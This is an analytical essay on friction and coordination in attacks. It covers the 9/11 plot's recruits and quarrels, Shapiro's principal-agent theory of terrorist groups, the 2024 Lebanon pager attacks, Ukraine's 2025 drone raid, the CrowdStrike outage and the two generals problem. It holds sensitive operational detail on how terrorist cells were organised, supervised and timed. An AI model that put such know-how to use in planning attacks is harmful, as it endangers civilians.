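The two Saudis, Nawaf al Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar, reached Los Angeles in January 2000. American intelligence had identified Mihdhar as he travelled through Malaysia, but both men entered the United States. They were supposed to learn English and then how to fly, but made little progress with either. In June Mihdhar went home to his family in Yemen, apparently without permission. Mohammed wanted to drop him from the operation, but bin Laden insisted on keeping him.

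Luck helped al-Qaeda find replacement pilots. Four Arab students from Hamburg had arrived in Afghanistan in late 1999, and three of them, Mohamed Atta, Marwan al Shehhi and Ziad Jarrah, became pilots for the attacks. They had meant to fight in Chechnya. According to the fourth, Ramzi Binalshibh, a chance meeting on a German train led them to Afghanistan instead. The last pilot, Hani Hanjour, already had a commercial licence when he arrived at a training camp in 2000. The Commission's staff point out that the first two men had failed early enough for others to replace them.

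Binalshibh was a Yemeni, and American officials rejected all four visa applications he made in 2000. He stayed abroad and became the link between Mohammed and Atta, who led the operation in the United States.

Mohammed said he had planned to use 25 or 26 hijackers. The 9/11 Commission identified at least nine recruits, all Saudis, who were candidates at some point but did not take part:

| What happened | Recruits |
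|---|---|
| Al Qaeda's leaders removed them | 2 |
| They could not get American visas | 2 |
| They backed out after airport officials in Bahrain questioned one of them | 2 |
| They withdrew, apparently under pressure from their families | 2 |
| American officials turned him away at the border | 1 |

If the list is complete, about a third of the 28 men chosen as hijackers dropped out. The losses were not all independent, since one brief conversation at an airport led to two of them.

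Mohamed al Kahtani was the last man on the list. On 4 August 2001 Atta drove to Orlando airport to meet him, but an immigration inspector was suspicious and Kahtani had to fly back to Dubai. He was probably meant for United Airlines Flight 93, which had four hijackers, while each of the other hijacked flights had five.

### Quarrels over people and dates

The Commission's staff thought disagreement among the plotters may have been their greatest weakness. Jarrah, who would fly United 93, resented Atta's authority and felt shut out of decisions. He spoke to his girlfriend and family almost every day and made five trips abroad. He also spent much of his time in the United States alone, because Binalshibh, who was supposed to train with him, could not get a visa.

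In July 2001 Jarrah flew to Germany on a one-way ticket. Mohammed was worried and discussed the matter with Binalshibh in code, referring to Atta and Jarrah as an unhappy couple. He warned that if Jarrah wanted a divorce, it would "cost a lot of money". Binalshibh met Jarrah in Germany, and after an emotional conversation Jarrah returned to the United States.

Around the same time, Mohammed had money sent to Zacarias Moussaoui, another al Qaeda recruit who was taking flying lessons in the United States. The 9/11 Commission suspects that Mohammed wanted a substitute in case Jarrah left, though he denied it. Moussaoui's flight instructor reported him, and immigration officers arrested him on 16 August. Mohammed did not find out until after the attacks. According to Binalshibh, Mohammed and bin Laden might have cancelled the operation if they had known. Poor communication, which usually hinders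 an operation, may have kept this one going.

Mohammed said that bin Laden pressed him to attack in 2000, when the pilots had barely started training, and suggested that simply bringing the aircraft down would be enough. In 2001 bin Laden asked for an attack on 12 May, and then for one in June or July. Mohammed said he refused each time because the teams were not ready. Mihdhar told a cousin that the attacks had slipped from May to July and then to September, which gives this account some support.

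In mid-August, Atta chose the date and reported it to the leaders. He wanted Congress to be in session. Bin Laden wanted to attack the White House, but Atta thought it too difficult a target, and the choice between it and the Capitol may still have been open two days before the attacks.

Atta could wait until his teams were in place, which gave him slack in the preparations that he would not have on the day. Before the Tet Offensive, by contrast, Hanoi set the date and then could not correct it. But Atta had only 18 other people to organise, and Hanoi could hardly have let 80,000 fighters wait until everyone was ready.

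Al Qaeda's leaders argued about whether to attack. Mullah Omar, the leader of the Taliban, which sheltered al Qaeda in Afghanistan, reportedly opposed it. Most of al Qaeda's own council reportedly did too when bin Laden told them in late August, but he went ahead.

Bin Laden was also careless about secrecy. Most of the hijackers did not learn the full plan until they reached the United States, and Atta had forbidden them to say goodbye to their families. But bin Laden dropped hints to important visitors and urged trainees at one camp to pray for an attack involving 20 martyrs. By that summer many people in al Qaeda knew that Mohammed was preparing to send operatives to the United States, and a CIA source reported this in June.

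### Shapiro's dilemma

Princeton political scientist Jacob Shapiro offers a general explanation for troubles like these in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013). He argues that terrorist groups are in most ways ordinary organisations, and that they suffer from a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to pursue your aims rather than their own. A company can ask its staff for reports, audit their expenses and dismiss them. A secret group can try the same things, but each report or meeting gives the police something to find, so leaders have to weigh control over their members against the risk of discovery.

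Marone (2014), in a review of the book, distinguishes two forms of this trade-off. The first concerns money, since careful accounts prevent waste and theft but leave a trail. The second concerns violence, because leaders who want only certain targets attacked have to instruct people and check on them. Shapiro thinks four things determine how much a group suffers:

- how far the members' wishes differ from the leaders'
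- how selective the violence has to be
- how unclear it is which attacks would help the cause
- how much pressure the government applies

A toy calculation, which is not Shapiro's, shows why the first of these matters so much. Suppose an unsupervised member has a 40 per cent chance of going astray. Each check by the leaders halves that chance but carries a 10 per cent risk of exposing the group. After n checks, the chance that the member stays in line and the group stays hidden is

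(1 − 0.4 × 0.5^n) × 0.9^n

That gives 60 per cent with no checks, 72 per cent with one, 73 per cent with two and 69 per cent with three. The leaders cannot do better than 73 per cent, however they supervise. If the member shares their aims closely enough to have only a 10 per cent chance of going astray, they do best not to check him, because one check lowers the figure from 90 per cent to about 86.

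Shapiro read 108 memoirs by people from 40 groups active since 1880, and found that disputes between leaders and members were common. He also used internal papers that American-led forces captured from al Qaeda in Iraq in 2007. They record arguments over tactics and spending, and show that the group's paperwork increased over time. Elsewhere he found audits, employment contracts with rules about holidays, and offers of money to less committed members if they left. Finally, he compared groups that faced roughly similar government pressure because they were part of the same conflict, in Tsarist Russia, Northern Ireland or the Palestinian territories.

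The captured papers are the better test, because Shapiro had developed his theory before he saw them. But they are not a random sample, since the records armies capture come from groups that keep a lot of them. Shapiro expects memoirs to understate infighting, because their authors would want to play it down. That seems only partly right, since a former member also has reasons to blame a failure on his comrades.

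Shapiro admits that the Provisional IRA, the main Irish republican armed group, appears to contradict his framework. Between 1976 and 1979 it reorganised into small cells, set up an internal security squad and trained its members to withstand interrogation. It became more secure and more efficient without losing much control. Shapiro argues that the IRA had adopted "new organizational technology", and that such innovations seem fairly rare. Marone asks what counts as such an innovation, and whether the trade-offs are less rigid than Shapiro claims. This is a good objection, because if a better structure can improve both secrecy and efficiency, the dilemma depends partly on how people have learned to organise.

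The 11 September plot fits the theory fairly well. Recruits backed out, Mihdhar went home, and Atta and Binalshibh had to travel to Spain in July 2001 to discuss progress in person. But in the days before they died, the hijackers sent back about $26,000 of al Qaeda's money that they had not spent. Shapiro can explain this by saying that committed members need little supervision. However, without a separate measure of what the members wanted, one can always explain obedience by shared aims and disobedience by different ones. The theory also explains less about bin Laden's hints, because he was the principal.

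### Flight 93 and the closing window

Atta, who led the attack, and another hijacker nearly missed American Airlines Flight 11. For reasons nobody knows, they had gone to Portland, Maine, the day before and had to take an early flight back to Boston that morning. Their luggage missed the connection.

According to the 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes*, the chapter of its report on the day itself, the four flights were all due to leave within 25 minutes of one another:

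| Flight | Due to leave | Took off | Hijacking began | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 7.45 | 7.59 | About 8.14 | 8.46 |
| United 175 | 8.00 | 8.14 | 8.42–8.46 | 9.03 |
| American 77 | 8.10 | 8.20 | 8.51–8.54 | 9.37 |
| United 93 | 8.00 | 8.42 | 9.28 | 10.03 |

The passengers on the first two flights had almost no chance to work out what was happening. On United 175 a man told his mother at about 8.59 that passengers were thinking of storming the cockpit, but the aircraft hit the South Tower four minutes later.

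United 93 sat in heavy traffic at Newark and took off more than 25 minutes late. Its hijackers waited 46 minutes before attacking, whereas the other teams had waited about half an hour or less. The attack began 25 minutes after the second crash in New York. At least ten passengers and two crew members phoned people on the ground, and at least five of those calls included news of the World Trade Center. According to one caller, they voted on whether to fight. They rushed the cockpit at 9.57. Six minutes later the hijackers, who must have thought they were about to lose control, crashed the aircraft about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington.

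The late take-off clearly helped the passengers, but it may not have been decisive. If the flight had left normally and the hijackers had still waited 46 minutes, they would have attacked at about 9.00, with nearly an hour still to fly. The passengers could still have heard about the attacks in New York by telephone. The smaller team of hijackers may also have mattered, and the two effects cannot be separated.

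What happened on American 77 suggests that news of the earlier crashes was not enough to make passengers try to retake the aircraft. Barbara Olson, a passenger, telephoned her husband some time after 9.15, and he told her about the two crashes. There is no sign that anyone on board tried to retake the aircraft. But only two people are known to have called from that flight, and Olson may not have had time to tell many others. On United 93, a group heard the news and had time to discuss it.

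United 93 received a warning only four minutes before the hijackers attacked. At 9.07 air traffic controllers in Boston had asked their national command centre to tell aircraft to secure their cockpits, but there is no evidence that the centre did so. At 9.19 a United dispatcher, Ed Ballinger, began sending warnings on his own initiative. He was responsible for 16 flights, and his message reached the cockpit of United 93 at 9.24. The captain, puzzled, asked him to confirm it at 9.26, and the hijackers attacked at 9.28.

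The military did worse, with nine minutes' notice of the first hijacked aircraft and none of the other three. At 9.21, 35 minutes after American 11 had crashed, air defence staff heard that it was still flying and heading for Washington. They sent fighters to intercept it, but a confusing flight plan led the pilots out over the Atlantic. The fighters were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon.

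At 9.49 the command centre asked the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control, whether to request fighters for United 93. The person who answered said that everybody had "just left the room". The air defence staff learned of the hijacking at 10.07, after the plane had crashed.

The hijackers faced much less friction that morning than the American government did. They lost that advantage to the few dozen people aboard United 93, who learned of the other attacks directly from relatives and did not need permission to act. Surprise had lasted less than two hours from the first hijacking. At 9.42 the Federal Aviation Administration's command centre learned of the Pentagon crash, and its operations manager ordered every aircraft in the country to land. About 4,500 did so without an accident.

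### London in 2005 and Paris in 2015

Two later cases show how much the results of such attacks can vary. Both plots led to an attack, but many do not.

On 21 July 2005, two weeks after suicide bombers killed 52 people in London, four men tried to bomb three Underground trains and a bus there. All four bombs failed to explode properly, which suggests a common cause, so having several bombers did not help. A fifth man abandoned his bomb. The attackers killed nobody, and the police had arrested all of them by the end of the month. The day after the attempt, officers shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man they had mistaken for one of the bombers.

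In Paris on 13 November 2015, three teams of gunmen and bombers killed 130 people over about three hours. Ninety people died at the Bataclan concert hall, but the three bombers outside the national football stadium killed only one person besides themselves. The other teams did not depend on the stadium attack succeeding, and most of the deaths came after the first explosions had alerted the police.

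One of the Paris attackers, Salah Abdeslam, survived. He said at his trial that he had changed his mind about blowing himself up. In 2022 the court rejected this and found that his explosive vest had not worked. If he had died or escaped, it might have been impossible to tell whether his part of the attack failed because of a principal-agent problem or faulty equipment.

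## Exploding pagers in Lebanon, 2024, and Ukraine's drone raid, 2025

On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon and Syria at almost the same time. Most belonged to members of Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed political movement and armed group. The next day hundreds of its walkie-talkies exploded too. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with small drones that took off from trucks near the bases.

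Unlike the recruits for the 11 September attacks, pagers and drones don't lose their nerve, quarrel with their leaders or get tired, though they fail in other ways. These two operations therefore come closer than any of the earlier ones to showing how friction changes when machines do the last part of the job, although people still did nearly everything before that.

### The radios and the pagers

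Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, started with the walkie-talkies. In CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*, two retired agents say the work began more than a decade before the attack and that Hezbollah bought over 16,000 of the radios. But fighters wore them only in combat, and otherwise most were in storage, where an explosion would have hurt hardly anyone.

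Mossad wanted a device that people would carry every day. Its head, David Barnea, described the resulting pager operation in a speech reported in Eichner's *Mossad head speaks for first time about Hezbollah pager operation*. The operation started in late 2022, and the first shipment, of only 500 pagers, reached Lebanon a few weeks before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Hezbollah began firing rockets into northern Israel the next day.

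Israel's defence minister and army command wanted to hit Hezbollah hard on 11 October. The Jerusalem Post reports that in the best case for Israel the radios could have killed as many as 15,000 fighters that day, but its sources say the real effect would have been far smaller. Most of the radios, Barnea explained, were still in Hezbollah's warehouses, and only Hezbollah could hand them out to its fighters.

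By September 2024 Hezbollah had about 5,000 of the pagers in use. At 3.30 p.m. on the 17th they started beeping all over Lebanon, and explosions reportedly continued for up to half an hour. The former agents say the operation mostly worked as planned. Elijah Magnier, an analyst who had spoken to Hezbollah members, said many pagers never went off (Fortune, 2024). Barnea said ten times as many pagers detonated as Israel had in place at the start of the war, which would be about 5,000, or nearly all of them. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but the attack could tolerate many duds because no pager depended on another working.

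Casualty figures for the two days also vary. CBS News reported about 30 dead, two of them children, and around 3,000 injured. Amnesty International (2024) put the death toll at 37 or more, including at least four civilians. In a statement published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2024), UN experts said that medical workers were among the dead and that about 500 people had severe eye injuries. The Lebanese government later raised the death toll to 42, at least 12 of them civilians.

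### The fear of discovery

A former Israeli official says in Axios' *Israel conducted Lebanon pager attack fearing Hezbollah was onto the operation* (2024) that Israel had planned to use the pagers in a surprise attack to open an all-out war. Its leaders then began to worry that Hezbollah was about to discover the operation. An American official described Israel's explanation for detonating the pagers when it did as "use it or lose it".

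The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised* summarises the most detailed version, which is from the New York Times. Earlier in 2024, Israel had used a drone to kill a Hezbollah technician who suspected that the radios contained explosives. On 11 September, Israel discovered that some pagers had gone to Iran for inspection. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu met his security chiefs on 16 September, and the pagers exploded the following afternoon.

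In *Full remarks* (2025), a speech in Jerusalem, Netanyahu said that Hezbollah had sent three pagers to Iran for scanning, and that he was furious to learn this had happened a few days earlier without anyone telling him. The scan might take only a day, so he ordered the attack at once. Israel had planned to open its campaign in Lebanon in October, but the campaign began about three weeks early, and the army lost the time it was supposed to spend preparing.

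The Jerusalem Post disputes part of this. It reports that Netanyahu had already decided by 12 September to launch a major strike on Hezbollah, that there had been similar scares before, and that the latest one moved the attack forward by a week or two at most. The accounts may conflict less than they seem. If the intelligence services learned of the inspection on the 11th and Netanyahu heard days later, he could have made his decision on the 12th without knowing about it. It is still disputed how much longer Israel would otherwise have waited. Netanyahu has an obvious interest in a story that makes him look bold, while the Post relies on unnamed sources and says there is a good deal it cannot publish. But in both accounts, fear of discovery brought the attack forward.

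A simple calculation shows why a hint of discovery has so much force. Suppose a coordinator has 500 devices in place and adds 400 a month, which is roughly how fast the pagers spread. If the enemy finds one device, all of them become useless, so discovery is a common-cause failure. Let p be the chance of discovery in any month. After n months, the average number of usable devices is

(500 + 400n) × (1 − p)^n

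This number keeps rising for 18 months if the monthly risk is 5 per cent, but peaks after eight months if the risk is 10 per cent. After 11 months, about as long as Israel waited, the coordinator has 4,900 devices, and another month would add only 8 per cent more. Waiting that extra month loses more than it gains if the risk for the month is above about 7.5 per cent. The risk must have been far higher than that once three pagers were awaiting a scan in Iran.

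The calculation covers only the devices, and the rest of the campaign was less ready. Israel could set off the pagers on any day it chose, but its army needed time to prepare. Netanyahu says that when the generals came back a few days later with three options, he rejected all of them and asked for a fourth.

Detonating the pagers also put the radios at risk of discovery, because Hezbollah's security officials started looking for other compromised equipment. *Israel Gambles on All-Out Confrontation with Hezbollah*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the second day's attack as another case of use it or lose it.

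The early start did Israel little visible military harm. Hezbollah's commanders could no longer trust their communications, so some met in person. An Israeli strike killed Ibrahim Aqil, who led Hezbollah's special forces, and at least 13 subordinate commanders. On 27 September Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah. Israeli bombing in those days killed more than 1,000 people, many of them civilians, and a ceasefire followed at the end of November. Barnea calls the pagers the turning point of the war. They clearly helped Israel, but it bombed so heavily straight afterwards that nobody can separate their effect from that of the bombing.

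### What the senders could not know

According to the former agents, the pagers could not track their owners, so when the message went out, Israel could not tell where a given pager was, who was holding it or who stood nearby. It knew only what sort of person Hezbollah was likely to have given a pager.

Mossad tried to limit the harm to others. The agents say they tested the pagers repeatedly so that an explosion would hurt only the holder and not the person next to them, and CBS News reviewed several videos in which bystanders were unhurt. When people outside Hezbollah asked to buy the pager, Mossad quoted high prices to deter them. But it could not control who carried one after the sale. Iran's ambassador to Lebanon was among the people with serious eye injuries, and some medical staff had pagers too.

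Nobody has established how many of the victims were fighters. Lebanon's foreign minister said most people with the pagers were civilians such as administrators. A Hezbollah official told Reuters that injuries had taken 1,500 fighters out of action. That would be no more than about half of the injured, though the official's count may leave out fighters with lighter wounds.

Legal critics focused on this ignorance. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Security Council in *Disrespect for international law is a matter of international peace and security* that striking thousands of people at once without knowing who had the devices, or what surrounded them, broke international law. He argued that an attack should not go ahead if the attacker cannot assess its likely effect on civilians. Amnesty International called for an international investigation.

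A separate objection is that the weapon itself may have been illegal. Israel is a party to Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans booby-traps made in the form of "apparently harmless portable objects". William Boothby, a retired British air force lawyer, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Exploding Pagers and the Law* (2024) that the pagers seemed to fall under the ban, though he based this on the first day's reports. Giacomo (2024) reports in *Israel's Use of Exploding Pagers May Violate International Law* that Brian Finucane of the International Crisis Group later saw a "strong basis" for the same conclusion.

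Two Israeli law professors, Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany, offered the fullest defence in the Lieber Institute's *Well, it Depends* (2024). They don't claim to settle the matter, because too many facts are missing. They assume Hezbollah gave most of its 5,000 new pagers to valuable military members, since it had about 30,000 fighters. Their test is whether Israeli officials could reasonably and in good faith have believed that the vast majority of the people affected would be lawful targets.

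They then suppose that Israel knew 5 to 10 per cent of the holders were civilians, but not which ones, and compare this with firing missiles that miss at the same rate, which the law does not forbid. They think "harmless" in the treaty means having no military use, and they found an early draft that exempted military equipment from the ban. They add that other ways of attacking Hezbollah's commanders, who lived and worked among civilians, would probably have hurt many more people.

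The missile comparison is the weakest part of this. Someone chooses each missile's target and can check what is around it first, but nobody chose where the pagers exploded. Boothby thought it probably reasonable to assume that military pagers would be with military users, and worried more about what the planners could have known about each explosion's surroundings. The 5 to 10 per cent figure is also only a supposition. If civilians held close to half of the pagers, the comparison would fail even by its own reasoning. The point about gentler methods also became much weaker once Israel bombed the same districts anyway.

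A person at the point of action may notice that the plan no longer fits. Off Omaha beach, officers looked at the waves and refused to launch their tanks. A soldier who sees a child can hold his fire. Whoever sent the message to the pagers could not see who was holding them, and after sending it could not make an exception for one that a child had picked up.

### Operation Spider's Web

Ukraine's drones had pilots who watched through cameras. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, says it used 117 drones against the bombers that fire cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. The operation took a year and a half to prepare, according to Militarnyi's *Operation Spider's Web*. American University (2025) says smuggling the drones into Russia took that long, but Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations says it took several months, which would leave time for planning beforehand.

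The drones reached four air bases: Olenya in the Arctic, Belaya in Siberia, and Ivanovo and Dyagilevo in European Russia. Grosswald's *The Deep Rear Is Dead*, a less reliable source than the others, also reports two failed attempts, one in the Amur region of the far east and one near Moscow. Air Data News reports that Russia acknowledged attacks in five regions, including Amur, so the Amur attempt is better supported than the one near Moscow.

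If a truck breaks down or someone stops it, every drone on board is lost. A plan with 117 drones therefore had far fewer than 117 independent chances of success, perhaps only five or six, one for each base.

Ukraine said it had damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft worth up to $7 billion, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). Air Data News reports a claim that the drones hit 34 per cent of Russia's cruise missile carriers. Russia admitted damage to several aircraft but disputed the scale. Outside counts were much lower than Ukraine's. Two American officials estimated that 10 warplanes were destroyed, according to AviationNews.eu's *U.S. Estimates Ukraine Destroyed 10 Russian Warplanes in Weekend Drone Strikes*. Militarnyi based its count on satellite images, drone footage and social media posts, and The Insider's *Operation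 Spiderweb* gives separate totals for satellite images and footage.

| Count | Aircraft |
|---|---|
| Ukraine's security service | 41 damaged or destroyed |
| American officials | Up to 20 hit, about 10 of them destroyed |
| Militarnyi | At least 13 destroyed: eight Tu-95 and four Tu-22M3 bombers, and one An-12 transport |
| The Insider | 15 destroyed on satellite images, up to 23 affected on drone footage |

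Part of the gap comes from counting different things. A drone can hit an aircraft without destroying it, and satellites may miss damage that doesn't leave a burnt wreck. Ukrainian footage shows drones landing on the radar domes of two A-50s, rare surveillance aircraft, but Militarnyi's list of destroyed aircraft contains no A-50. Khomenko's *Ukraine’s Drones Wipe Out 13 Russian Warplanes in Deep Strikes* reports the figure of 13 for a Ukrainian outlet, so the lower counts aren't Russian propaganda. The two satellite-based totals are each about a third of Ukraine's claim. In 1967 the CIA could count 57 per cent of the aircraft Israel claimed, though that claim covered only destroyed aircraft, not damaged ones.

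Militarnyi places all the losses it counts as confirmed at Olenya and Belaya, two of the four bases the drones reached. By these counts, Ukraine used eight or nine drones for every aircraft it certainly destroyed. That was still a very cheap way to destroy a bomber, and it put no Ukrainian pilots at risk over the bases.

### Pilots and software

People flew the drones. Chatham House says the SBU operated them remotely, and American University says the operators were miles away from the aircraft they were attacking. The role of the onboard software is much less certain. Grosswald reports that it could recognise the outlines of bombers and that the drones had autonomous modes to cope with delays in the control link, but not how many drones finished their flights in those modes.

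The footage doesn't show whether a person or software guided the drones, because a skilled pilot or software trained on pictures of the aircraft could each land a drone precisely on a radar dome. The best-supported description is that people flew the drones remotely with some automatic help, so it would be wrong to treat the raid as an example of an AI choosing and attacking targets by itself.

Unlike the pagers, the drones had pilots who could change targets during the attack. A bomber may have moved since the planners studied the airfield, and a pilot watching a live picture can then pick another. CBS News' *Aftermath of Ukraine drone strike on Russian bombers seen in satellite photos* shows what look like burn scars and debris on the same airfields as intact aircraft, so the pilots had more than one possible target. The pilots were also safe from danger, which Watts lists first among his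 eight sources of friction.

The tradeoff was that each drone needed a working connection. The pager attack used the network only to deliver a message to each device. A drone under remote control needs its link until the end of the flight, and delay or interference can spoil the attack at any moment. Software that takes over when the link fails reduces this problem, but then no one can change the target or call off the attack.

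### Where the friction went

Both attacks were short compared with their preparation, which took Israel about two years for the pagers and Ukraine 18 months for the drones. Most of the ordinary human problems arose during that time. When a Mossad agent first showed Barnea the pager, Barnea was furious and said that nobody would buy such a big device. The agent took two weeks to persuade him. Israel's leaders were still divided on the eve of the attack, and according to Barnea, Netanyahu went against the prevailing view in the room. These arguments resembled those within al Qaeda before September 2001. They did less harm than a disagreement on the day of the attack would have, because there was time to have them.

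Some of the people involved did not know they were part of an operation. The saleswoman who offered Hezbollah the pagers did not know she was working for Mossad, and the truck drivers in Russia apparently suspected nothing either. This extreme compartmentalisation avoids much of the principal-agent problem that Shapiro describes, since a driver who thinks he is delivering ordinary cargo has no reason to back out or warn anyone. But he also has no reason to hurry, avoid a particular road or keep curious people away from the truck, so the coordinator has to hope that his normal behaviour suits the plan.

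Unlike Hanoi before the Tet Offensive, Israel could change the date of its attack at the last moment, and it carried out the attack within about a day. Every pager that was switched on and in range could receive the message, although no signal can guarantee that separate machines act at exactly the same moment. Communication among the Israelis was harder than signaling the pagers, if Netanyahu is right that the news from Iran took days to reach him.

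Concealment became harder the longer the preparations went on. A technician who doubted one radio endangered all 16,000, whereas a soldier who has doubts on the morning of an attack endangers only his own part of it. Israel responded to the technician's suspicion by killing him, and Netanyahu says it also bombed a scanner on its way to Lebanon. These measures gave Israel more time, but other members of Hezbollah still had doubts about the pagers.

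Neither attack could easily be repeated. "We can't use the pagers again because we already did that," one of the former Mossad agents told CBS News. The Israeli pilots of 1967, by contrast, could go back for targets they had missed. When an attack depends on the enemy not knowing about the devices, the attackers get one attempt, or two if they are quick, as with the radios, and any faults they missed in preparation will remain.

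These two cases don't show that such operations usually work, because failed ones are less likely to become public. When someone finds the devices before they go off, the attacker keeps quiet and the intended victim often has reasons to do the same. One such failure may have occurred within days of the attacks in Lebanon. According to Turkish media, Turkish intelligence seized 1,300 more pagers at Istanbul airport, in a shipment bound for Lebanon.

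## The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 and the limits on machine coordination

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike is an American company whose security software protects airlines, hospitals, banks and government agencies. The outage was an accident, but it shows that one coordinator can cause widespread failure by sending the same faulty instruction to millions of machines that all carry it out.

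### The missing value

CrowdStrike's program, called a sensor, runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can monitor everything else on the computer, but a fault in it can crash the whole machine. To keep up with new methods of attack, CrowdStrike regularly sends the sensors small settings files that specify what to look for.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to February 2024, when a new version of the sensor added a way to detect misuse of the links through which Windows programs exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs to check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. For months the mismatch did no harm, because every settings file accepted any value in the 21st position. On 19 July CrowdStrike released a file that required a specific value there. The sensors tried to read the missing input, ran past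 the end of the list into other memory, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had several chances to catch the mistake. It had run 12 automated tests, but all of them accepted anything in the 21st position, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped. An automatic checker passed the new file because it compared the file with the definition, which was itself wrong about what the sensor supplied. Four earlier files had worked on customers' computers, which gave CrowdStrike confidence in the fifth, but none of the four had used the 21st value.

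### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the file at 04:09 Universal Time and withdrew it at 05:27. Only Windows computers that had a recent version of the sensor and were online during those 78 minutes could receive it. It was just after midnight in New York and early morning in London, so many office computers there were probably switched off, while servers that run all night were exposed.

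TechTarget reports that Microsoft estimated the 8.5 million affected machines at less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. Their failure caused so much disruption because of who owned them. An attacker who only wanted chaos might be satisfied with that, but one who needed to disable every Windows computer would have missed more than 99 per cent of them.

Recovery was much slower than the crash, and uneven. Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already crashed. The sensor loads early when a computer starts, so a restarted machine could crash again before it fetched the corrected file. Staff had to repair many computers one at a time. Some virtual machines on Microsoft's cloud service recovered after repeated restarts, as many as 15 according to 404 Media's *To Fix CrowdStrike Blue Screen of Death Simply Reboot 15 Straight Times*. Major airlines reported progress the next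 day, but the effects continued into the following week.

CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that customers restored many systems within hours, and that by 29 July the number of Windows sensors online was about 99 per cent of its level before the update. That number normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so recovery was close to complete after ten days. But the figure covers all Windows sensors, including any that never crashed, so it doesn't show how long a typical affected machine was out of use.

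### Identical machines

The outage was a common-cause failure, like those caused by the current at Omaha and the dust over Iran, but this time the weakness was in the sensors themselves. Because CrowdStrike's millions of sensors were all alike, it could direct them with one file, and one bad file could crash them all. Copies of a single AI model may share errors in a similar way.

Having machines fail together is not always a disadvantage. Suppose an operation uses 1,000 machines, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing. If they fail independently, about ten will fail every time. If they are identical and can only fail together, all of them will fail in one operation out of 100 on average and none will fail in the rest, so the average loss is still ten machines per operation.

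| Chance that enough machines work | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| The plan needs all 1,000 | About 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| The plan needs any 900 | Almost 100% | 99% |

If a plan needs every machine to work, the coordinator is therefore far better off with identical machines, provided a shared fault is unlikely. A mixture is a little safer when the plan can tolerate losses. But if identical machines do share a fault, the coordinator can lose all of them at once.

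Using a mixture of operating systems protected some organisations in July 2024. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and were unaffected. But a mixture also requires someone to write and test a version of each instruction for every kind of machine.

### Releasing in stages

The usual remedy is to release an update to a few machines first. CrowdStrike did this with new versions of the sensor, releasing them to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The settings files skipped these stages because they were meant to respond quickly to new threats. A customer who had delayed the latest sensor could therefore still see machines crash if the older version contained the new feature.

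After the outage, CrowdStrike stopped sending these files until 7 August, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* (2024). New files now go first to a small test group, known as a canary. If nothing goes wrong, they go to larger and larger groups, with a wait after each. Customers can also decide when to accept them.

If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to one in every thousand of those 8.5 million computers and then waited, about 8,500 would have crashed, and engineers could have withdrawn the file before it reached the rest. But with four stages six hours apart, the last machines would receive a good update 18 hours after the first, leaving some customers without the new protection for that long.

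The delay between stages would usually ruin a simultaneous strike, because the first stage would warn the victims. An attacker can test on private copies, as Mossad did with its pagers, but CrowdStrike also tested privately, and its fault appeared only when a real file differed from the test files in a way nobody had thought of. An attacker might still be able to run a secret live trial if it left no trace or looked like an accident.

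A routine check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one within a week. A more careful coordinator, human or AI, could expect fewer mistakes of this kind. But mathematicians and computer scientists can prove that some limits on coordination apply to any coordinator, however careful or clever.

### The two generals problem

In the two generals problem, two divisions of an army are camped on hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have not yet agreed on a plan and can communicate only by sending a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. Neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. The problem first appeared in print in 1975, with gangsters instead of generals, and the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced the military version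 in 1978.

General A might send General B a message proposing an attack at dawn. A needs a reply to know that the message arrived. B sends one, but he doesn't know whether it reached A, who won't attack without it. B therefore needs a reply to his reply, and so on. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, add that every messenger gets through safely that night, and the generals still can't agree to attack.

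The proof works by removing messages one at a time. Suppose a set of rules guaranteed that the generals would attack together or not at all, and sometimes led them to attack.

1. Take a night when they attack, and find the last message to arrive beforehand. Say it went from A to B.
2. Imagine the same night, except that this message gets lost, along with anything either general sends later. A sees exactly what he saw before, so he still attacks.
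3. The rules guarantee that nobody attacks alone. B must therefore attack as well, even though the message never reached him.
4. The generals have now attacked with one message fewer. Repeat the argument until no messages arrive at all.
5. The generals now attack without having heard anything from each other. But they began with no plan, so they would not do that. The rules cannot exist.

Halpern and Moses prove that even if the second division is allowed to arrive late, no rules can guarantee that when one general attacks, the other will eventually follow.

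### Common knowledge

Their explanation is that the generals need common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

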